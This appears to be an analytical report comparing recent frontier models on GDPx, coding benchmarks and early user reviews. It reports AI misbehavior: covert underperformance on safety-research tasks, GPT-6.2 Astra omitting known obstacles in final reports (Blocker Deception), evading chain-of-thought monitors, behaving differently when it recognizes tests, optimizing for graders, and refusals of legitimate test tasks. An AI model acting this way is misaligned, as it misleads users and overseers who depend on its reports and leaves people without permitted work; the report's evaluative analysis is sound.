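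If all 206 tasks had equal weight, Astra's score would equal solving about 40 of them, Fable's about 34 and Carbon's about 22. A lead of six tasks is a small basis for ranking Astra above Fable, and some of that lead could be luck. Fable's lead over Carbon is about twice as large.

### How much of the lead comes from alignment

Each domain makes up one eleventh of the score, so an overall lead of 2.9 points equals a lead of about 32 points (2.9 × 11) in a single domain.

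Astra leads by almost as much in alignment. Mowshowitz quotes SemiAnalysis as reporting that Astra scored 37.6% there, about four times the previous best, Fable 5.2's 9.3%. This 28.3-point difference adds about 2.6 points to Astra's overall lead, and the other ten domains together add only 0.3.

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 domains | 19.3% | 16.4% | 2.9 points |
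| Alignment | 37.6% | 9.3% | 28.3 points |
| Average of the other ten | about 17.5% | about 17.1% | about 0.4 points |

Allowing for rounding in the published scores, Astra's lead on the other ten domains is about 0.2 to 0.5 points. If alignment has the average number of tasks, Astra's advantage there is about five tasks, all from one partner, Fleet.

Alignment matters much less to the comparison with Google's Carbon. Even if Carbon scored zero in alignment, it would average at most about 12% on the other ten domains, at least five points behind both Astra and Fable. GDPx is therefore much stronger evidence that Astra and Fable are ahead of the other models than that Astra is ahead of Fable.

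SemiAnalysis attributes much of Astra's gain in alignment to healthcare and insurance tasks, in which the model asked for permission before acting and didn't leak personal data. These behaviors are useful in an agent that handles medical records or insurance claims, but a model could acquire them without becoming more intelligent. Insurance tasks therefore affect the ranking, even though SemiAnalysis left insurance out as an industry.

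Mowshowitz doubts that the result means much, commenting that "the alignment of alignment metrics leaves much to be desired." He considers Astra poorly aligned and very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted. If so, a high score on a test of good behavior may be a poor guide to how the model behaves in ordinary use. The score also isn't especially high in absolute terms, since Astra earned less than 40% of the available credit.

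Alignment explains less of GPT-6.2 Astra's improvement over GPT-6 Astra. The older model scored at most 9.3% in the domain, so alignment contributed between 2.6 and 3.4 of the 9.7 points Astra gained overall. The other ten domains must have improved by an average of seven or eight points. Mowshowitz says the gains were concentrated in the science-heavy domains, which fits Astra's first place on Terminal-Bench-Science.

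GPT-6 Astra already led in materials science and, by a wide margin, in recursive self-improvement. Kan and colleagues found that models from the same family sometimes have very similar strengths, so GPT-6.2 Astra is probably strong in both. Gemini 4 Neon leads in biology, and SemiAnalysis calls GPT-6.2 Astra bad at software engineering. The firm's paywalled November 26 article discusses individual domains further.

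### Blocked and refused attempts

Some of the low scores in cybersecurity, biology and alignment are caused by safety classifiers rather than a lack of ability. OpenAI and Anthropic run these separate filters alongside their models to block requests or answers judged dangerous. A task that asks a model to break into a computer system may trigger one even if the system exists only for the test. The model then produces no usable work, and the attempt can score zero.

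The launch results suggest that this affects who comes first. Muse Wonder Full was fourth overall, but Kan and colleagues called it the best available model for cybersecurity "by a meaningful margin." They thought Gemini 4 Carbon led in biology probably because its classifiers were weaker. In late November they similarly attributed Neon's lead in biology to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refusing more often.

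A model can also refuse a task without a filter. OpenAI seems to have moved some of GPT-6.2 Astra's protection from the filter into the model. Kan and colleagues found that the new model's classifiers are weaker than GPT-6 Astra's, but that the model refuses tasks that the older classifiers blocked. Those tasks get the same score whether a classifier blocks them or the model refuses them.

The difference may matter more to customers. A developer can switch off a separate filter for users it trusts, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5.2, but a trained tendency to refuse is probably harder to remove for only some customers.

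Kan and colleagues say that classifiers "sandbagged" the overall scores of Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, meaning that filters outside the models lowered the scores. SemiAnalysis isn't accusing either model of sandbagging in the usual AI safety sense, which is deliberately performing below its ability.

A separate finding about GPT-6 Astra is closer to the usual meaning. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an OpenAI report that the model met about 10% of hidden grading criteria when researchers presented coding tasks as safety research, and about 16% when they presented matching tasks as AI capabilities work. Most of the gap remained after OpenAI excluded open refusals. Even in this case, an OpenAI researcher said the company had no evidence of a strategy, and suggested that the model found the tasks suspicious but didn't want to refuse outright.

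Blocked attempts could in principle have kept Fable out of first place. If Anthropic and OpenAI both removed their safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, Fable would have to gain about 16 points more than Astra in each domain to catch up through these two alone. That is a large difference for a model that averages about 17% outside alignment. A smaller effect would be enough if classifiers also reduced Fable's alignment score, which was 9.3%, but SemiAnalysis attributes much of Astra's advantage there to how it behaved on tasks it did attempt.

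### The leaderboard without the blocked domains

SemiAnalysis also publishes a leaderboard that leaves out cybersecurity, biology and alignment. Eight domains remain, and each counts for 12.5% instead of 9.1%. In the November 26 version, SemiAnalysis began giving partial credit to get more information from the finance and legal tasks.

Kan and colleagues think either leaderboard could reasonably be called the correct one. The case for the full version is that customers have to live with the safeguards. A biologist whose requests the model refuses gets no benefit from its abilities, so a zero accurately describes its usefulness to them. The case for the eight-domain version is that a refusal doesn't measure intelligence, so when measuring capability, it seems unfair to score a model the same for declining a task as for trying and failing.

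These arguments apply to different needs, and a buyer can usually tell which one is relevant. The full leaderboard is useful to a security company, though the cybersecurity scores alone are better. A chip designer will rarely trigger a biology filter, so it has little reason to mark a model down for having one. A government that wants to know what a model could do if someone got around its safeguards can't rely on either version, because one counts blocked work as failure and the other omits the most dangerous subjects.

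The eight-domain version also removes more than the effect of safeguards. It leaves out alignment, the domain that gives Astra most of its lead, along with the credit Astra earned there for protecting personal data. Removing alignment alone would lower Astra's average from 19.3% to about 17.5% and raise Fable's from 16.4% to about 17.1%. SemiAnalysis could have excluded only the blocked attempts, but then it would have graded each model on a different set of tasks and favored a model that refused the hardest ones.

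Kan and colleagues report that OpenAI comes first on both leaderboards. This is the best evidence from GDPx that Astra's first place doesn't depend entirely on alignment. However, the eight-domain version changes both the domains and the grading, so either could explain a model's movement between the two tables. It also isn't directly comparable with the launch version, for which SemiAnalysis described only the removal of the three domains.

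### Cost per task on GDPx

OpenAI's cost advantage is recent. Kan and colleagues placed six models on the GDPx cost frontier at launch, and only three were OpenAI's. From lowest score to highest, the six were GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5. The chart covers average costs from about $1 to $50 per task and omits Muse Wonder Full, which had no public price.

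GPT-6 Astra was not on that frontier because Carbon scored higher and cost less. Opus 5.5 scored 1.1 points higher than Carbon. It cost three times as much, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, a Turkish news report on the launch.

By November 26, the only model on the frontier not from OpenAI was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at the very low end. Only Astra outscored Fable 5.2, so Astra must have cost less per task to push Fable off the frontier. The two have the same list price for new input and output, so Astra probably used fewer tokens. Carbon also dropped off the frontier, so an OpenAI model, probably the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, now scores at least as high for less money.

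This is consistent with Artificial Analysis's results. Fable 5.2 is on Artificial Analysis's cost frontier because it has the top score on the Intelligence Index, but it isn't on the GDPx frontier because it doesn't beat Astra on score or price.

A success also costs much more than an attempt. If a model costs $10 per attempt and succeeds 19.3% of the time, each success costs about $52 in tokens. The user must then work out which attempts succeeded, which may take an expert on tasks this difficult. If checking takes an hour per attempt, each usable result requires about five hours of the expert's time, which would usually cost far more than the tokens.

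## Results on software engineering benchmarks

The subtitle of SemiAnalysis's November 26 article calls GPT-6.2 Astra "bad at SWE" (software engineering). The published scores directly support this criticism only in the sense that the model codes no better than GPT-6 Astra. It probably also trails Claude Fable 5.2. But it is not a poor programmer by current standards, since it matches GPT-6 Astra, which was among the best coding models of the autumn.

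### The GDPx verdict

Datacurve supplied all the software engineering tasks in GDPx. Gemini 4 Carbon led the domain at launch, though Kan and colleagues wrote only that it "edges out the win". If Datacurve supplied an average number of tasks, about 19, solving one more on all three attempts would raise a model's domain score by roughly five points, which could account for Carbon's lead.

The open part of the November article gives no software engineering scores for GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.2 or Carbon. "Bad at SWE" is therefore SemiAnalysis's judgment, and the size of the gap is unknown.

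The verdict is consistent with Astra's first place, because software engineering makes up only one eleventh of the GDPx score. Astra could score zero there and still reach 19.3% overall by averaging 21.2% in the other ten domains. If it trailed Fable by 20 points in software engineering, it would lose 1.8 points to Fable overall, which is less than its 2.9-point lead.

GDPx tasks are also hard enough that a model could do badly on them and still handle routine bug fixes and small features.

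### No gain on the Coding Agent Index

The best evidence on whether Astra improved comes from Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra when run at max effort in Codex, OpenAI's coding harness. GPT-6.2 Sol scored three points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol.

In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) described results on three components. Terminal-Bench 4.0 consists of tasks that a model does by typing commands into a terminal, DeepSWE of software engineering tasks, and SWE-Atlas-QnA of questions about code.

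| Model in Codex | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | DeepSWE | SWE-Atlas-QnA | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 56% | 68% | 62% | 62 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% | 72% | 54% | 55 |

GPT-6 Astra's three scores average exactly 62, so the overall score apparently weights them equally. GPT-6 Astra scored seven points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol overall but four points lower on DeepSWE.

GPT-6.2 Astra's overall score was flat, but its component scores may have changed in ways that offset each other, as Sol's probably did. Sol fell 14 points on SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA, which by itself would lower an equally weighted index by nearly five points. Its index score fell by only three, so Sol must have gained about five points in total on the other two components. Sol may have become slightly better at writing code and worse at answering questions about it. Artificial Analysis doesn't say whether Astra followed the same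 pattern.

Both Astras were tested with the same harness and effort level, so differences in these cannot explain the lack of a gain. Comparisons between companies are harder to interpret because the harnesses differ as well as the models, and a company can raise its position by improving either. Artificial Analysis tested Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, and it tied GPT-6 Astra at 62. Claude Opus 5 scored 60, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, in Meta's own harness, scored 54.

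The result at max effort is also weak evidence of how the model performs at the lower settings that many programmers use. Artificial Analysis found several effort levels of GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol on the index's cost frontier. Buyers can therefore get good value from the new models even though Astra's top score hasn't changed. GPT-6 Astra cost $7.09 per task on this index at max effort.

### Terminal-Bench 4.0

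Terminal-Bench 4.0 is part of both Artificial Analysis indexes. In one of its 66 tasks, the model must write a faster version of part of NetworkX, a Python library for analyzing networks. The new code must give the same results as the original on many kinds of graph and run at least 5,000 times faster on pairs of random 300-node graphs. The instructions set out these conditions in detail, including which features the model can ignore.

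OpenAI published its own figures with GPT-6 Astra. The Next Web (2026) reported that the new model scored 57.9%, up from 37.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis got similar results in two separate runs:

| Model | OpenAI's figure | Artificial Analysis, Intelligence Index | Artificial Analysis, in Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 59% | 56% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 52% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.3% | 40% | 37% |

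GPT-6 Astra's three scores differ by at most three points, or two tasks out of 66. Differences this small between models are therefore weak evidence that one codes better. GPT-6 Astra's DeepSWE scores are further apart. InfoQ (2026) gives OpenAI's result as 74.1% on version 1.1, while Artificial Analysis measured 68% in Codex. Different settings or benchmark versions could account for this.

Kan and colleagues consider Terminal-Bench 4.0 saturated. The September results showed little sign of this. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by seven points and GPT-5.6 Sol by 19, but still failed about 27 of the 66 tasks on an average run. Stronger models have come out since, and the top scores may now be close.

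If GPT-6.2 Astra's score on this component is also flat, at around 56%, the reason may be that no model could reasonably pass the remaining tasks. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, another popular coding benchmark, were broken, which puts that benchmark's practical maximum near 70%. The audit didn't cover Terminal-Bench 4.0, whose maximum could be much higher.

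### FrontierCode 2.0

FrontierCode 2.0 is closer to a programmer's daily work, because it grades changes on whether a project's maintainers would accept them. According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), more than 20 experienced open-source developers built the tasks from projects they maintain and spent over 40 hours on each task.

The instructions omit a lot, so a model has to work out for itself that it should follow the project's conventions, reuse existing code and write tests that would catch real bugs. Cognition also checks for thoroughness. For example, a prompt may describe a bug in one part of the code when the same bug exists in a neighboring part, and a thorough programmer would fix both.

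Graders give partial credit, but a change that fails any blocking check scores zero, so a score of 43% doesn't necessarily mean a model solved 43% of the tasks. It might have earned full credit on 43% of them and zero on the rest, or passed the blocking checks on more of them but earned only partial credit on some.

Cognition published these launch scores on October 27, with each model at its best effort level:

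| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 points |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 points |
| Muse Wonder | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 points |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 points |

The new version has larger tasks than version 1.1, with reference solutions that change 67% more files and 89% more lines of code on average. The larger tasks hurt the weaker models' scores most. GPT-6 Astra's lead over Grok 4.7 grew from about six points to 14, while its gap with Opus 5.5 stayed below three points.

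These scores predate GPT-6.2. OpenAI said that Sol came within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra, but that doesn't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra has passed GPT-6 Astra's 42.8% or Opus 5.5's 45.5%. Newsroom America's summary of the launch gives figures for GPT-6.2 Astra's gains over GPT-6 Astra in professional work and science, but none for coding.

Astra may still have improved on FrontierCode. Two known improvements explain less than half of its five-point gain on the Intelligence Index. OpenAI reports a nine-point gain on Terminal-Bench-Science, which adds 1.35 points to the index, and the gain on HLE-Diamond adds at least 0.4. The other three points or so came from the remaining evaluations, possibly including FrontierCode. A seven-point gain on FrontierCode would add about one point to the Intelligence Index but wouldn't change the Coding Agent Index, because FrontierCode isn't among the components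 that Artificial Analysis described in September.

Safeguards could also have lowered Astra's score. FrontierCode 2.0 includes security patches, and OpenAI says the tighter limits on cybersecurity help it launched with GPT-6.2 also restrict some legitimate security work. But Kan and colleagues don't list software engineering among the GDPx domains where safety classifiers interfere, so the effect on ordinary coding is probably small.

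### GPT-6 Astra against the Claude models

If GPT-6.2 Astra codes about as well as GPT-6 Astra, the many tests of the older model help show where the new one ranks. Their results conflict on how GPT-6 Astra compares with Fable 5.1.

Epoch AI, a research organization, combines results from many benchmarks on a single scale. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee put GPT-6 Astra first overall with 166, ahead of Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162. GPT-6 Astra also set a record of 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164, behind Fable 5.1 with 167. That three-point gap is fairly large on this scale, since GPT-6 Astra led GPT-5.6 Sol by only four points overall.

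Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) also ranks Fable 5.1 first, with 38.8% of attempts successful, and GPT-6 Astra second. The startup licensed private code from companies and tested agents on problems such as billing, taxes and moving customers between systems. Because the code was private, no model could have seen the solutions on the public internet. But the benchmark has only ten tasks, so each one accounts for ten percentage points of the score.

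*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) found the opposite order by a wide margin, with GPT-6 Astra scoring 63.7% and Fable 5.1 scoring 46.5%. Opus 5.5 led with 67.3%. The benchmark has 100 tasks from 87 open-source projects in 11 programming languages. Working engineers wrote the requests, which are typically about 150 words long, and the typical reference solution changes 471 lines. Like FrontierCode, the benchmark gives partial credit and penalizes changes that a maintainer would refuse to merge. Each model attempted the tasks five times in the same harness.

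| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, software engineering | 164 | 167 | – |
| Real-SWE | second | 38.8% (first) | – |
| Coding Agent Index | 62 | 62 | – |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (Intelligence Index run) | 59% | 52% | – |
| ExpertCrowd-SWE | 63.7% | 46.5% | 67.3% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 42.8% | – | 45.5% |

Fable 5.1 leads GPT-6 Astra on two of these tests, trails it on two and ties it on one. The choice of harness may partly explain these mixed results. Fable ran in Anthropic's own Claude Code when it came first on Real-SWE and when it tied on the Coding Agent Index, but Pigott ran every model on one platform.

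Opus 5.5 scored slightly higher than GPT-6 Astra on both tests that include the two models. Pigott found that the 3.6-point gap on ExpertCrowd-SWE was not statistically significant, even with 100 tasks run five times each. The 2.7-point gap on FrontierCode could easily be chance too, though the agreement between the two tests is weak evidence that Opus 5.5 is better.

In September and October, GPT-6 Astra was roughly level with the best Claude models at coding. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, which Gangwar said made big gains in coding, while Astra's score on the Coding Agent Index hasn't changed. GPT-6.2 Astra therefore probably trails Fable 5.2 now, which fits SemiAnalysis's verdict. The size of the gap is much less certain, as is Astra's position against Google's models. Carbon led the GDPx domain at launch, but Cognition's launch comparison includes the weaker Gemini 4 Argon instead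 of Carbon.

### OpenAI's coding claims

On its launch page, OpenAI advertised GPT-6.2 as better at coding and included a section on "cleaner code style". Newsroom America's summary also lists better frontends (the parts of a program that users see) for websites, games and 3D design. OpenAI also says that both models perform better on demanding tasks while using fewer output tokens.

Most of this can be true even if a model's score on the Coding Agent Index is flat. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives a messy program that passes every test the same mark as a tidy one. Artificial Analysis also found some support for the frontend claim, since human graders ranked Astra first at building interactive 3D experiences. A programmer who mostly builds web pages might reasonably see GPT-6.2 as an upgrade.

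The claim that coding has improved in general has weaker support. FrontierCode would be a good test because it grades design and adherence to project conventions as well as whether the code works. OpenAI's comparison of Sol with Astra on that benchmark is about price, and is not evidence that either writes better code than GPT-6 Astra did.

### How good the best models are

FrontierCode measures models against an absolute standard, roughly what a careful maintainer would accept. The best model at launch earned less than half the available credit. Every model tested in October fell well short of the standard, and GPT-6 Astra ranked second among them. Cognition says that models still struggle to infer what users want and to foresee the long-term effects of their changes, so people have to step in.

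Reliability is also a problem for all the models. On 80 of the 100 tasks in ExpertCrowd-SWE, no model earned full credit on all five runs. A programmer who gives any of these models a large change to an unfamiliar project should expect to review the result carefully.

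## The ts-rust compiler test and reports of stalls and omissions

The most specific complaint about GPT-6.2 Astra comes from Theo Browne, a programmer with a large following among developers. According to the news outlet Implicator, Browne asked Astra to make a compiler called ts-rust faster and smaller. Astra worked for seven days without improving it and made it 56% slower. It then worked for four more days without changing anything.

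### The compiler

TypeScript is a version of JavaScript that lets programmers state what kind of data each part of a program handles. Its compiler checks the program for mistakes, such as passing text to a function that needs a number, and converts it to ordinary JavaScript. In a large project the check can take more than a minute, and programmers may run it many times a day.

pingdotgg's *ts-rust* is an experimental port of the TypeScript 7 compiler, which means a rewrite in another programming language, in this case Rust. Pingdotgg is the GitHub account of Browne's company, so Astra was working on a real project that Browne knew well.

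Agents have done well at similar work. *tsrs* (Schwenk, 2026) describes a different Rust port of TypeScript, written entirely by agents. The port cut the time that Owner, a restaurant software company, needs to check its code from 80 seconds to 7. Browne's request therefore wasn't absurd, but Astra's result can't be compared directly with Schwenk's. Schwenk compared a new compiler with the one Owner used before, while Astra started from a compiler that was already in Rust, so the easiest gains may have been gone.

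The 56% figure could mean that each run takes 56% longer, so a ten-second check now takes 15.6 seconds, or that the compiler processes 56% less code per second, so the same check takes almost 23 seconds. Compiler timings vary a little from run to run, which is why Schwenk used the median of 20 runs to compare tsrs with another compiler. But a slowdown of this size is probably too large to be noise.

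### How much one failed project can prove

Browne's two goals may have conflicted. A fast compiler often has extra code for common cases that skips slower general steps, and it may store results to reuse. Deleting such code makes the compiler smaller but slower, so Astra could have slowed the compiler by trying to shrink it. A request with a clear priority, such as making the compiler as fast as possible without letting it grow, would have been a better test. The NetworkX task in Terminal-Bench 4.0 is much closer to this because it has a fixed speed target.

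The test also didn't include a run by a rival such as Claude Fable 5.2 with the same code, instructions and time, so it's unknown whether Fable would have done better or stalled too. Browne gave cost figures for Claude Opus and earlier OpenAI models, but these are his own accounting and can't replace that comparison.

The result looks bad even without comparing Astra to another model, because Browne's compiler would have been faster if Astra had done nothing. Speed is easy to measure, and Astra had a week. A careful programmer would have timed the compiler before and after each change and undone any that slowed it down for no good reason. Many benchmarks can't record this kind of harm because their lowest score is zero. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a model that makes a program slower gets the same zero as one that leaves it alone.

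Browne may have tested a version of Astra from before the release. He published a long post on why he hated the model within hours of the launch, according to 极客公园's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark. If the post drew on the ts-rust project, most of the eleven days must have come before November 17. OpenAI's reply that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements could then apply to Browne, but a last-minute change seems unlikely to have turned a week of failure into a good result.

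The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, also had problems with long unattended runs. Over a weekend in September, Armin Ronacher, the creator of the web framework Flask, had it run what he called a software factory. The goal was a version of Python with a different way of running many jobs at once and different rules for variables. The model chose its own workflow, kept its own notes and started other agents to do parts of the work. Ronacher (2026) reported in *Astra for Coding* that after 35 hours and about 4 billion tokens, it had produced a lot of code but "absolutely nothing of value." He used a ChatGPT subscription, but at the developer prices of the time, the tokens would have cost at least $4,000, even if all of them had qualified for the cached rate.

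Ronacher called the model incredibly impressive and praised its use of computers and its grasp of complex topics, but he didn't know how to use it for real software engineering. His experience is also a single case, and his request was even more open-ended. Together with Astra's flat coding scores, it suggests that this weakness may have carried over from GPT-6 Astra, so a user who goes back to that model might see the same stalls.

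### Other early testers

Eight minutes after the launch, the entrepreneur Matt Shumer posted that the model was more or less unusable and advised against using it. Eight minutes is too short for a serious test, so he had presumably used the model before its release. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who is usually patient with new models, found it very unstable and odd. He also called it OpenAI's first frontier release since GPT-4.5 without clear progress, 极客公园 reported.

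Mollick's second point conflicts with the test results, at least if it covers every kind of work. GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index and doubled its score on GDPx. But if GPT-6 Astra already handled nearly everything someone asked of it, a model that solves more of the hardest problems would seem no better to them, and more confusing replies would make it seem worse.

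Dan Shipper, who runs the media company Every, and Adam Holter also reviewed the model early. An Adam Holter is one of four people credited with writing SemiAnalysis's November 26 article on GDPx, which ranks Astra first. The byline gives only the name, so he may not be the same person. If he is, his review and the article shouldn't count as fully separate sources.

Max Weinbach, a technology analyst, viewed the model favorably. Mowshowitz also found people who liked it, though they were a minority.

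These reports are not a representative sample, because the testers chose their own tasks and whether to post, and people with strong opinions are more likely to post. Software developers are probably overrepresented among them. That would make the reaction more negative than it would be among scientists, since coding is one of the areas where Astra has improved least.

### SemiAnalysis's reply and Altman's concession

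Kan and colleagues argue that reactions on Twitter reflect how pleasant a model is to work with more than how capable it is. They think most influencers there don't work on problems hard enough to push the best models to their limits. They don't dispute the complaint, and call OpenAI's newest models "extremely unpleasant to work with."

Kan and colleagues blame the way OpenAI trained its models. They think OpenAI pushed reinforcement learning very far while using poor examples for supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards good results. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers. This combination could produce a model that finds correct solutions but explains them badly, though Kan and colleagues are outsiders guessing about OpenAI's training.

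The reply answers Mollick's complaint better than Browne's, because a confusing answer can still be correct, and an expert may put up with it to get a solution that no other model can find. Browne's complaint is about the work itself. Speeding up a compiler is a demanding job, and Astra's version would still have been slower if the model had been friendlier. SemiAnalysis's own results fit this complaint, since it also calls Astra bad at software engineering.

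Pleasantness and capability are also harder to separate than this argument requires. Mowshowitz describes Astra as very intelligent but lacking wisdom, because it can solve extremely hard problems and still struggle to work out what the user wants. He says that it often drifts beyond the task and is most useful when the user can set up the work to require little judgment. Most benchmark tasks are set up this way, with written instructions and a fixed scoring rule. In an ordinary project, a model that misreads the request may solve the wrong problem.

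Altman conceded part of this in the launch-day post that announced the models. He promised to make future releases nicer to work with, but argued that Astra's abilities were extraordinary even if using them took a little extra work. OpenAI therefore probably knew about the problem before it released the model. Altman addressed tone and clarity, but not the problem of a model that works for days without results.

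### Blocker Deception and Broken Search Tool

Someone who leaves a model to work alone often learns about the work only from the model's final response. OpenAI tests whether that response is honest about problems and publishes the results in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a test called Blocker Deception, in which a blocker is an obstacle to completing the task.

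The model works on a task, runs into an obstacle, and then writes a final response to the user. The trial counts as a failure if the response leaves out an obstacle that the model knows about. Suppose a company asks a model to update all its customers' addresses, which are stored in five files, and the model finds that it can't open one of them. An honest response would say that one file still needs updating. If the model updates the other four and reports only that the addresses are up to date, it fails the test.

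GPT-6.2 Astra left a known obstacle out of its final response in 22.28% of trials, compared with 11.09% for GPT-6 Astra. The rate doubled in eleven weeks. This increase is unlikely to be due to chance unless the test is very small. With 200 independent trials per model, for example, the gap would be about three times its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference.

OpenAI suggests that its push for concise answers caused the increase. A model that has learned to keep its final response short may leave out the obstacle along with less important details. If so, "deception" is a misleading name for at least some of the failures, because the model may not be trying to fool anyone, even though the user is left with the same false impression.

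If OpenAI is right, asking for a complete list of unsolved problems should bring the rate back down. Rerunning the trials with that instruction would be a simple check. Conciseness is a weaker explanation for why some early testers saw Astra report unfinished work as complete, since an accurate report would be about as short.

Leaving out a 100-word warning saves only about half a cent at Astra's price of $40 per million output tokens. The average task on the Intelligence Index costs $4 with Astra at max effort, according to 极客公园. The price cut alone would have lowered the cost to about $4.77, so GPT-6.2 Astra also seems to use roughly 16% fewer tokens than GPT-6 Astra. Most of that saving must come from the work before the final response, because the response is a small part of the total.

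In the related Broken Search Tool test, the model's search tool doesn't work, and the risk is that the model answers from memory and lets the user think it searched. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays OpenAI's safety overview, which describes both GPT-6.2 models as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but more likely to omit known obstacles. The overview doesn't single out a decline on this test.

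OpenAI ran these tests on its own models. It has little reason to exaggerate a fault in a product it is launching, so the unflattering result is easier to believe. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), OpenAI's October system card, already includes both tests, so the company didn't invent them for this release. But the published comparison covers only two OpenAI models, so it doesn't show whether Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 Carbon would leave out fewer obstacles.

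The rate in everyday use could also be quite different from 22%. Some models behave better when they recognize a test, and OpenAI found more signs of this recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. If recognition affected the Blocker Deception results, the true rate would be higher. But the test concentrates on tasks with an obstacle, and many everyday tasks have none, so the share of all Astra's reports that leave something out could be much lower.

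OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks. The increase in omissions is thus a step back in one area, and the similar scores on most other alignment tests give little reason to think Astra has become less honest in every way.

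### Missing facts in GPT-6.2 Sol's answers

Artificial Analysis provides outside evidence of omissions, but for GPT-6.2 Sol rather than Astra. It traced Sol's 14-point fall on SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA, the firm's test of answering questions about code, to answers that left out key facts.

This fits OpenAI's explanation, because a push for shorter answers could affect both models. A complete answer to a question about code may need several facts. Suppose a programmer asks why a website logs people out too early, and the cause is a short time limit in one file that a setting in another file overrides. An answer that mentions only the time limit is true, but changing that limit will have no effect.

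However, Sol left out facts about somebody's code, while Blocker Deception measures whether a model admits to problems with its own work. A model could get worse in one respect without getting worse in the other.

The result also may not apply to Astra, whose score on the Coding Agent Index was flat. Gains on the other components could have offset a similar fall, but the flat score doesn't show that there was one. OpenAI's own test is stronger evidence that Astra omits things.

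### How unreported failures affect the value of a score

A task score shows how often a model succeeds, but it doesn't show which attempts succeeded, which the user also needs to know. Suppose a model completes 80 out of 100 tasks. If it clearly reports the other 20 as unfinished, the user can accept the 80 and deal with the 20. If it reports all 100 as finished, its score is still 80%, but the user has to check every task.

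The effect grows quickly as tasks get harder. The table is based on three assumptions: every failure comes from an obstacle the model has noticed, the model omits that obstacle from its response at the rate OpenAI measured, and a response that mentions no obstacle looks like a success.

| Tasks completed out of 100 | Unreported failures with GPT-6.2 Astra | Share of apparent successes that are failures | Same share at GPT-6 Astra's rate |
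|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 4.5 | 5% | 3% |
| 50 | 11.1 | 18% | 10% |
| 20 | 17.8 | 47% | 31% |

An occasional spot check might be enough for easy tasks. But at a success rate of 20%, close to Astra's score on GDPx, almost half of the apparent successes would be failures. A slightly less capable model that always reported its obstacles could be more useful for tasks this hard, because the user would waste far less time on bad results.

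The real figures would differ. Even a model that reported every mistake it detected would miss some, so some failures would look like successes. This problem is separate from Astra's high hallucination rate, but in both cases users can't tell the good answers from the bad ones by reading them.

Errors can also build up when one job depends on another. If a company gives GPT-6.2 Astra five jobs in a row and each one meets an obstacle, the chance that it mentions all five obstacles is about 28%, compared with 56% for GPT-6 Astra, assuming the trials are independent. An omission in the first job could spoil the later ones, which may rely on an incomplete file.

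One way to catch omissions is to have a second model read the first one's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. This has become less dependable. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning, and could sometimes avoid detection when researchers told it to. According to the overview that Mowshowitz relays, GPT-6.2 Astra is even better at evading such monitoring in some tests. A log of the commands the model ran is a better place to look for some obstacles, such as a file that wouldn't open. For a job like Browne's, the user can time the compiler before and after the work, which takes minutes and doesn't depend on the model's account.

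## Rankings by task and by other evaluators

GPT-6.2 Astra came first or tied for first on most of the other outside tests from November. The main exception is ARC-AGI-3, where Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness. Astra scored 100% on that test with one harness and 70.3% with another. Epoch AI's index is the only one of these tests meant to measure general ability.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

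Astra scores 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), level with Fable 5.2. The index combines results from 41 benchmarks into a single scale, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Models don't have to be tested on all of them. If two models share no benchmarks, Epoch can still compare them through other models that were tested on some of the benchmarks used for each.

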